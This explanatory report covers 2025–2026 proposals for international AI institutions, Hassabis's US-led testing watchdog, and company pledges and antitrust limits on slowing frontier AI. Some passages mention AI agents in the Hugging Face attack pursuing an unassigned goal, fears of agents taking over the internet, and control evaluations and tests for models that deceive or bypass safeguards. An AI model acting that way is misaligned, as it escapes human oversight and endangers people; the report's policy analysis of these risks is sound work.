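A government can restrict chip exports on its own, but it can create an international institution only if other countries agree to join. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had the most ambitious ideas among leading AI executives in 2025 about what such institutions should do. By July 2026 he was proposing an American watchdog, funded mostly by AI companies, and hoping that other countries would adopt its standards later.

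### What the executives asked for in 2025

Hassabis described three bodies in an interview in February 2025. One would resemble CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries run together. Leading researchers would work together there on the last steps towards AGI and try to make them as safe as possible. Another would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and would look for unsafe AI projects elsewhere and deal with them. He wanted a third body above both, similar to the United Nations, where many countries would help decide how to use the resulting systems.

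Hassabis said much less about how to create such institutions. At the AI Action Summit, an international meeting held in Paris in February 2025, he said regulation "has to be international" because nations would otherwise compete. He thought governments, companies, academics and civil society all needed to take part, but Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* reported that he had no specific plan for bringing them together. He found the world's record on climate change discouraging.

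In April a journalist asked Hassabis what kept him up at night, and he named international standards and cooperation. He wanted standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). On 2 June he told the South by Southwest festival in London that cooperation was essential "because the technology is across all borders", but that it was unfortunately "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context" (The Star, *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'*).

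Hassabis still held to the idea of a shared laboratory. At Davos in January 2026, he said he had always dreamed that developers would "collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as AGI came close, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

In a statement Anthropic published after the Paris summit, Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had given too little attention to keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and the coming economic disruption. He expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted all three issues at the top of the next summit's agenda, but he did not ask for any new institution.

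Most of Amodei's specific requests at the international summit were for things a government could do by itself. He wanted governments to enforce the transparency of companies' voluntary safety plans. He also wanted them to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI acting on its own, including through outside evaluators, "for developers building in their countries". He asked them to monitor how AI was changing work.

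His first concern, that authoritarian countries might use AI to dominate others militarily, is even an argument against a body that every country can join. If a CERN for AI admitted China, China would gain access to some of the most valuable research in the field.

In November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) set out two possible futures. If AI spreads like earlier technologies, ordinary policy should be enough. If superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt, the company thought it would "probably" have to work closely with agencies of several countries, such as their AI safety institutes. It said they should coordinate on bioterrorism and AI that improves itself.

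Governments would find it much easier to cooperate on engineered pathogens than on self-improving AI. An engineered pathogen threatens every country, so each gains when another prevents an attack. Self-improving AI is dangerous too, but it might also give whoever builds it a decisive advantage, so a government could sincerely want joint rules and still fear that its rival would cheat.

In May 2023 Altman and two of his OpenAI co-founders wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It would cover any project above a certain capability or amount of computing power. In its 2025 document, OpenAI asked agencies to coordinate but did not propose giving any of them new powers.

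### What a CERN for AI would need

Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954 because none could afford to build the best particle accelerators alone. Member states pay in proportion to national income, together contributing well over a billion Swiss francs a year, and each has one vote on the governing council. Scientists from universities around the world, including those in non-member countries, run experiments on the shared machines. Under the treaty, CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available.

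Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a research coalition of this kind as an increasingly prominent proposal. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, says the basic idea is to pool the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian AI project, which could have sites in several places.

Funding is an obvious difficulty. Amodei expected the most advanced AI to cost tens of billions of dollars, which is at least a decade of CERN's budget. Rich governments could raise that much if they thought it urgent. But they would be paying for something that private companies are already building, whereas no company ever wanted to build CERN's accelerators.

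The hardest question is what role the companies would play. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best researchers and chips, the international laboratory would be one more competitor, and probably a slow one. Hassabis wanted collaboration on the final steps toward AGI, which seems to require the companies to stop working on those steps separately. He did not say whether Google would hand over its work, who would decide when AGI was close enough for that, or what would happen if one company refused.

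An AI version of CERN would also have to drop the duty to publish. Physicists can safely publish how they found a new particle, but a laboratory that published the files of a model able to design pathogens would create the danger it was meant to prevent. Once some results are secret, members have to agree on who may see them and who may sell them. CFG's *CERN for AI*, a Brussels think tank's proposal for a European version, calls for a structure for sharing benefits among the participating governments and businesses, and for a way to include countries outside the EU.

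CERN's history suggests that even a body without secrets depends on relations between governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's members decided to end cooperation with Russia when the agreement expired in November 2024. The United States and China seem unlikely to keep a joint AGI laboratory open through a comparable crisis over Taiwan.

### How the atomic agency works

The IAEA, which began work in 1957, is best known for checking that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It does not run a shared laboratory of that kind. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

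Each of these countries declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors visit, compare the declaration with the operator's records, and measure the material themselves. They leave seals and cameras to record what happens between visits. After Iraq concealed a weapons programme from them, the agency drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors ask about more activities and take samples at undeclared sites. Many countries have accepted it, though it remains optional.

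The agency cannot punish a country that breaks its obligations, but its 35-member Board of Governors can report the country to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a mixed record. It detected problems in North Korea and Iran, but detection did not lead to a peaceful solution in either case. Inspectors found that North Korea's nuclear declaration was false, and the agency's board referred the country to the UN Security Council in 1993. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and within weeks Iran had suspended its cooperation with inspectors.

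### What inspectors could check in AI

An inspectorate for AI would first need something to count. Nuclear inspectors can count uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and which instruments can identify. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Countries could declare their large data centres, the number of chips in each, and every training run above some threshold.

Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, as in California's law. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would take about 2.9 million days to reach the threshold, and 30,000 chips would take a little over three months. A site that size draws tens of megawatts of power. Inspectors with satellite images, electricity records and chip sales data would have a good chance of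 finding it.

Inspectors would have trouble establishing what a data centre was doing, because the same chips that train a new model can run an old one to answer customers' questions, and both uses take a lot of electricity. Inspectors would need records from the chips themselves, along with some assurance that nobody had falsified them. AI companies regard such records as trade secrets, and governments might well regard them as military secrets. A cheat could also split a training run among several smaller sites, although this would make it slower and more complicated.

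The threshold would also soon stop being useful. If better methods alone kept cutting training costs fourfold a year, the rate Amodei described, then after three years a developer could match today's 30,000-chip model with fewer than 500 chips. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold and visiting more buildings, many of them used for harmless work. By contrast, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not changed much in decades.

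Finished models are even harder for inspectors to track. Inspectors can weigh a stock of plutonium and notice if some is missing, but copying a model's files leaves the original in place. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to concentrate on training, before there is a finished model to copy.

These obstacles would make inspections less certain, but even a moderate chance of getting caught may deter a country from starting a secret project. The political obstacles look more serious. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons, and those five accept inspections only at sites they volunteer. The United States and China have the most advanced AI developers, so an inspectorate that treated them as leniently would miss nearly everything that matters. Both countries could also veto any Security Council action against them, so an AI treaty would need a penalty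 other than referral to the Council.

The nuclear treaty's bargain would be hard to copy too. A country that accepts AI inspections could receive access to the best American models in return, but it can already download capable Chinese models without agreeing to inspections.

### Which parts the executives left open

| Proposal | What the executive or company specified | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
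| Hassabis: research body like CERN | Joint work on the last steps to AGI, with safety as the aim | Members, budget, whether companies would stop their own work, who could see or sell the results |
| Hassabis: inspectorate like the IAEA | Monitoring of unsafe projects | What counts as unsafe, what countries must declare, access to private data centres, penalties |
| Hassabis: forum like the UN | A say for many countries in how to use the systems | Voting rules, and whether decisions would bind anyone |
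| Amodei: stronger national measures and summits | The risks to measure, and enforcement of transparency about safety plans | Which governments would act, and what would happen if only some did |
| OpenAI: coordination among agencies | Two subjects, bioterrorism and self-improving AI | Which countries, what they would do together, and when they should start |

Hassabis gave the fullest account of what international institutions for AI should achieve, but left governments to decide nearly everything about how the institutions would work. He was answering an interviewer's question, so it would be unfair to expect a draft treaty. The parts he left open are the ones governments disagree on, though, and a treaty whose members agreed only on its purpose would have little effect.

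OpenAI's suggestion needed much less agreement. The United States, eight other countries and the EU had formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, so officials could have started with a meeting. China was not a member. The members could still do useful work on bioterrorism, since they could at least improve tests and safeguards for their own companies' models. But an agreement about self-improving AI without China would cover only one side of the main rivalry.

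### What governments did

#### Paris and Vice President Vance

The AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, drew participants from more than 100 countries. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI, so it does not address the military dominance that worried Amodei. According to The Star, 58 countries, including China, France and India, called for closer coordination on AI governance. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement.

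The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration for nearly opposite reasons. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector" and that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government complained that the declaration was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Changes that satisfied Britain would probably have made the declaration even less acceptable to Vance.

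Many campaigners sided with neither of them. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes "extreme disappointment" among civil society groups that had welcomed Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. An international agreement can therefore lose support from people who want a stronger one.

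#### China's organisation

On 26 July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai (China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025)). Three days earlier, the American AI Action Plan had recommended countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

China carried out the proposal in less than a year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries soon joined, though the organization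 was still settling its leadership and governance in August. The United States is not a member.

The World AI Cooperation Organization is independent of the UN (Caixin Global, 2026), but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as promoting international cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are closer to the forum Hassabis proposed than to his proposed inspectorate. Membership may still attract countries like Ethiopia or Laos, which have no frontier developers and little influence over existing ones, as a route to technology and training, but it would not give them or anyone else a way to check a Chinese laboratory.

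#### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote that created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The reports must be "non-prescriptive", meaning that the experts may describe a problem but not tell governments what to do about it. Governments and others discuss policy at the Global Dialogue, which the resolution scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027.

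The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change more than it resembles CERN or the IAEA. It could still help with the first problem an inspectorate would face, which is getting governments to agree on what to declare. They will not agree on that if they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. But the panel depends on information that companies choose to publish.

The United States soon said openly that it opposed anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the administration would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. The administration was therefore willing to consider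 using AI to help enforce a weapons ban, but it objected to international inspection of AI itself. The related threat of bioterrorism was one of the two subjects OpenAI would raise in November.

#### The call for red lines

More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, signed a call for AI "red lines" published on 22 September 2025, just before the UN General Assembly's annual debate. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. They left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested examples, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human approval.

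Several signatories worked for frontier developers, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. This proves little about their views, since executives decline to sign open letters for many reasons. But an employee's signature does not commit a company, and a public promise from any of the three would have given governments a starting point.

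Trump and Xi's November agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions is the closest the two leading AI powers have come to a red line, with a few weeks left before the deadline. It covers one of the signatories' concerns, but neither leader has explained how the other could verify it.

#### The summit in India

Amodei had hoped the summit after Paris would focus on his three issues. India hosted it in New Delhi in February 2026, called it the AI Impact Summit, and gave much of the agenda to economic development and wider access to AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration.

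The companies' commitments in New Delhi were similarly modest. They promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve how they test their models in more languages. The data sharing partly met Amodei's request for economic monitoring, but neither commitment addressed his security concerns.

Altman told the summit that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI, an idea he had raised in 2023. Within about a day of his remarks, Kratsios, who led the American delegation, repeated there that the administration rejected global governance of AI. This left Altman's proposal without the backing of the US government, whose support it needed most.

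### Hassabis's American watchdog

The executives adjusted to Washington's position. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and Amodei asked them not to "splinter" into different national systems, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

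Hassabis gave details a month later in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation that brokers fund, but the government's Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so FINRA can end a firm's business by expelling it.

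The new body would devise tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, and for signs that a model was trying to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every three months. A model would count as frontier-class if it scored above a certain level on a set of benchmarks, so a start-up with a weaker model would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market.

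Developers would help design the early tests, and the body would later write its own and keep them secret. National laboratories and federal agencies would help with tests related to national security.

| Question | Hassabis's idea of February 2025 | Hassabis's plan of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge? | Many countries | A board with a majority of independent members, under US government oversight |
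| What is the main work? | Joint research, monitoring of unsafe projects, and a forum | Testing models before release |
| Who pays? | Not specified | Mostly AI companies |
| What gives it power? | Not specified | Eventually, control of access to the American market |
| What is the role of other countries? | Members from the start | They might later agree on shared standards |

The 2026 plan is much more practical because it needs only one government to act, relies on a market that developers can hardly do without, and starts with tests that companies already allow. But it drops most of the 2025 idea's international features. Foreign governments would have no vote on the tests, and the plan does not include a shared laboratory. Under the plan, the body could still coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, which would serve one purpose of the earlier scheme.

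Hassabis could reasonably answer that an American body would do more good than a global one that does not exist. The events of 2025 support him, since the most influential government rejected global governance outright. But his plan would work less well against the danger he described to Axios. He expected that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control might have serious cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). His rules would apply to foreign and open models as well as American ones. However, a Chinese developer that gives its model away earns nothing from that model in the American market, and Americans could probably still download it after it failed the test. The United States would need China's cooperation to prevent that, and the plan postpones seeking it.

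### How others responded

Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argued that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei now agreed on a rough framework of outside tests led by the United States, but differed on who should have the final say. Altman's version, set out in the *Financial Times*, was the most international. He wanted an American-led forum to certify countries as well as companies, and to use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

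Altman calls this an IAEA for AI, but the comparison is a little loose. Many governments negotiated the IAEA's statute, and the United States does not decide who belongs. His forum would work more like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to combat money laundering. The task force has no treaty, but it can blacklist countries that ignore its standards, which makes banking difficult for them. In an article using the same example, Brookings argued that the G7 should accept the executives' offer of common standards only if governments could enforce them and civil society helped to write them. Otherwise, it warned, companies would gain the convenience of uniform rules while governments would only appear to act.

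China was unlikely to accept an American body of either kind. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted that China had just called for an organisation open to every country, and said it was unclear why foreign developers would submit to American approval, except to sell in the United States. Two days after Hassabis published his plan, the 29 countries signed their agreement in Shanghai. The result could be one institution that includes the leading American developers and another that includes many more governments, with neither able to inspect both American and Chinese laboratories.

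The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asked whether a body funded by the developers could ever tell them to stop. FINRA's example is somewhat reassuring, because it fines and expels firms that fund it. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can easily survive losing one. A body that depended on three or four developers would find it much harder to act against any of them. A legally required fee collected by the government would help, and Hassabis's plan allows for one.

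In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wrote that everyone agreed AI needed guardrails, and that the dispute was about "who writes them" and whose interests they protect (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Hassabis had offered independent experts and open-source developers seats on the board, but no foreign government or company was guaranteed one.

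The Trump administration was divided. Hassabis said in July that the "noises" he was hearing from it were "very positive", and officials drafted an executive order to set up a public-private body. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to Li Jia (2026), who summarised a report by The Information for the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got involved. Trump, meanwhile, dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

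Other governments still wanted international oversight of frontier AI, and 21 countries and the EU called for it on 22 September 2026. The next day, Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that OpenAI had also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI, one of the two subjects from its November 2025 document.

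By then the three companies were planning to start a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The organisers had not settled whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. They hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, roughly when Hassabis had wanted his watchdog to open. Without a law behind it, however, the body could not keep a model that failed its tests off the American market.

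## Agreements among rival companies, including agreements to slow down

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned their joint standards body mainly to agree on how to test models and report incidents. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would be a much bigger commitment, because each company would give up time it could use to get ahead of the others. OpenAI raised the possibility of such an agreement in November 2025, and by September 2026 the leaders of four large developers had publicly supported a slower pace. They had announced no binding agreement by early December, and American competition law might forbid one.

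### Why neither company slows down alone

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer, has one serious rival, Pellam. Each has just finished training a model and can test it for either one month or four. The table shows what Larkfield expects to earn from its model, in millions of dollars, after allowing for the chance of a costly accident.

| | Pellam tests for four months | Pellam tests for one month |
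|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield tests for four months** | 500 | 100 |
| **Larkfield tests for one month** | 450 | 300 |

Pellam's position is the same. If Larkfield knew that Pellam would wait, it would wait too, because it would earn 500 by waiting and 450 by rushing. But if Pellam rushes, Larkfield earns only 100 by waiting and 300 by rushing. Larkfield should therefore wait only if it is more than 80% sure that Pellam will. It cannot see what Pellam is doing internally, so it will probably rush. Pellam reasons the same way, so each company will probably earn 300, when it could have earned 500 if both had waited.

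A shared rule would define "four months". Without one, Pellam might start counting before training ended and honestly believe that it had kept the agreement. Outside evaluators working in both companies, or some other check, could then raise Larkfield's confidence above 80%. That would be enough here, since neither company gains by breaking the agreement if the other waits.

A more valuable head start would make the problem harder. If rushing alone earned $600 million, Larkfield would rush even if it were certain that Pellam would wait. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described the real companies' situation. Checking compliance does not solve it, because each company would still profit from breaking the rule. A government could solve it by changing the payoffs, for example with a $250 million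 fine for rushing. Larkfield would then earn $350 million from rushing if Pellam waited and $50 million if Pellam also rushed, and in either case it would earn more by waiting. A law would also bind a third developer that had never joined the agreement.

The real companies may well face the harder version. Amodei argued in 2025 that a country's temporary lead could become lasting once AI helps to build better AI. An executive who believes the same about companies will value a head start very highly.

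### OpenAI's document of November 2025

In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote that the leading developers should agree on safety principles and exchange safety research, findings about new risks and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". Its most specific suggestion was a common standard for "AI control evaluations", which test whether a company's safeguards would hold if a model tried to get around them.

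Sharing findings was the easiest part. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models that summer and published the results. OpenAI did not say what mechanism might reduce racing.

OpenAI was also tentative about slowing down. It recommended safety research that could help with "global decisions", such as whether the whole field should slow as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, but it left those decisions open. It was firmer that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to "robustly align and control" it. But a rule about deployment might still allow a company to build such a system and keep it in-house.

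In the document, OpenAI said that AI at "around today's capability levels" should spread everywhere, and that most developers and open-source models should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". But it doubted that typical regulation could do much about superintelligence, and expected to need a new kind of oversight for it, with "accountability to public institutions" still coming first.

OpenAI did not say how to tell when the first situation had become the second. It described current systems as closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, and was fairly confident that AI would make significant discoveries from 2028 on. If OpenAI was right, governments had perhaps three years to create the new kind of oversight.

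OpenAI compared shared standards to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives. A city can keep a building empty until it meets the code, but OpenAI named nobody who could hold developers to the shared standards in the same way. None of its suggestions for cooperation among companies had a date or an enforcer. The rough trigger for a slowdown was the approach of recursive self-improvement, but OpenAI gave no measure of how close was too close.

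### A ban, and offers to pause if others do

Two weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but not Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk or Zuckerberg. OpenAI and Meta were openly trying to build superintelligence, so by signing, Altman and Zuckerberg would have been asking governments to outlaw their own companies' plans.

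The signatories were clearer than OpenAI about when a restriction should end, but they did not settle who would judge whether scientists agreed or who would enforce the ban. The institute's 2023 letter had been more specific, asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. No developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out.

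Hassabis told Bloomberg in Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, though he did not expect that to be easy. In April he said that Google DeepMind was "only one actor" among several leading developers (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). A promise to pause if everyone else does requires no action while nobody else is pausing, but it is still useful because if every developer made it sincerely, they would mainly lack a rule and a way to check that it was followed.

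Anthropic made a similar written offer on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*. The paper reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argued that stopping alone would only "change who the front-runner is". A credible pause would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but the company left those terms for later discussions.

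The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. He also thought a pause was impossible because "Elon Musk would never slow down".

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the blogger Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI.

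The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Preparing first made sense, since companies cannot rely on a verification method that does not exist, but it also meant that no signatory's employer had to change anything yet.

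OpenAI had just paused on its own for a while. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to stop training its models temporarily. A developer can evidently bear a short pause after an accident that puts its own security in doubt, but stopping for months because of a danger that has not yet appeared is much harder.

#### September: support for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of AI agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about these dangers from the weaker models of the time.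 With current models, he thought, they could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk.

He did not want to halt training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's, would check each company's safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
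- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Evaluators inside a company could provide the check that Larkfield needed. Amodei was vaguer about the rule they would be checking. He said American companies should slow by no more than their lead over Chinese developers, but he set no limit on how fast they could develop AI.

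His rivals responded the same day, 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk's reply makes Giansiracusa's prediction seem less reliable, though none of the three promised a specific delay.

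OpenAI had been asking for a mandatory federal law since June. Three days before Amodei's essay, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI had left that question open in November 2025. Lehane said the company would work with its rivals on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Lehane still wanted to spare start-ups and small developers.

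#### Objections from Washington

David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Each company was free to slow down on its own, but a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might still refuse to go first, like Larkfield, so the dare would not show whether the companies were sincere.

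The administration preferred that companies supervise themselves. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence, covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Audits and board oversight might catch carelessness, but they do not limit how fast a company works.

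Others objected to letting companies set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to "police and regulate itself", and noted that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was then winning.

#### November: a waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law's five elements were risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

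Amodei's most concrete idea for slowing down is the speed limit, which would require a company to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later models. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would wait only 14. He said the company might lengthen the period, and that even a short wait would keep a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

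Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay had let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay is better evidence of restraint than his endorsement of a principle, because the company gave up at least six weeks that its competitors could use.

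The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagined, as an optimistic case, that Anthropic was six generations of Claude away from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited, losing only the extra help the new model could have given them.

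The example of Larkfield and Pellam roughly predicts the gap between 14 days and 60 days. Anthropic would do a little on its own but wanted a law before it did more. The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What triggers it | How long it lasts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nothing further; the ban would apply at once | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
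| OpenAI's possible slowdown, November 2025 | Approach of recursive self-improvement | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's offer to pause, June 2026 | Other leading developers verifiably pause | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period, November 2026 | A company finishes training a new frontier model | 60 to 90 days | The government, if Congress passes a law |
| Anthropic's own waiting period, November 2026 | Anthropic finishes training a new frontier model | 14 days | Anthropic |

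### Why competitors may not simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. If steelmakers agree to make less steel, the price goes up. A court could treat an agreement among AI developers to delay new models the same way.

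Safety may not be an adequate legal defense for such agreements. Felstead describes a case in which an engineers' association banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could reply that their risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the market, and a court might be more sympathetic to them. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and its lawyers may not want to take that risk.

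The agreements most likely to work also carry the most legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself whether to stop, the scheme would raise little legal concern, but the companies would have little reason to trust one another. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would give them that reason, but would also be strong evidence of an agreement to restrict output.

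#### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers across the country.

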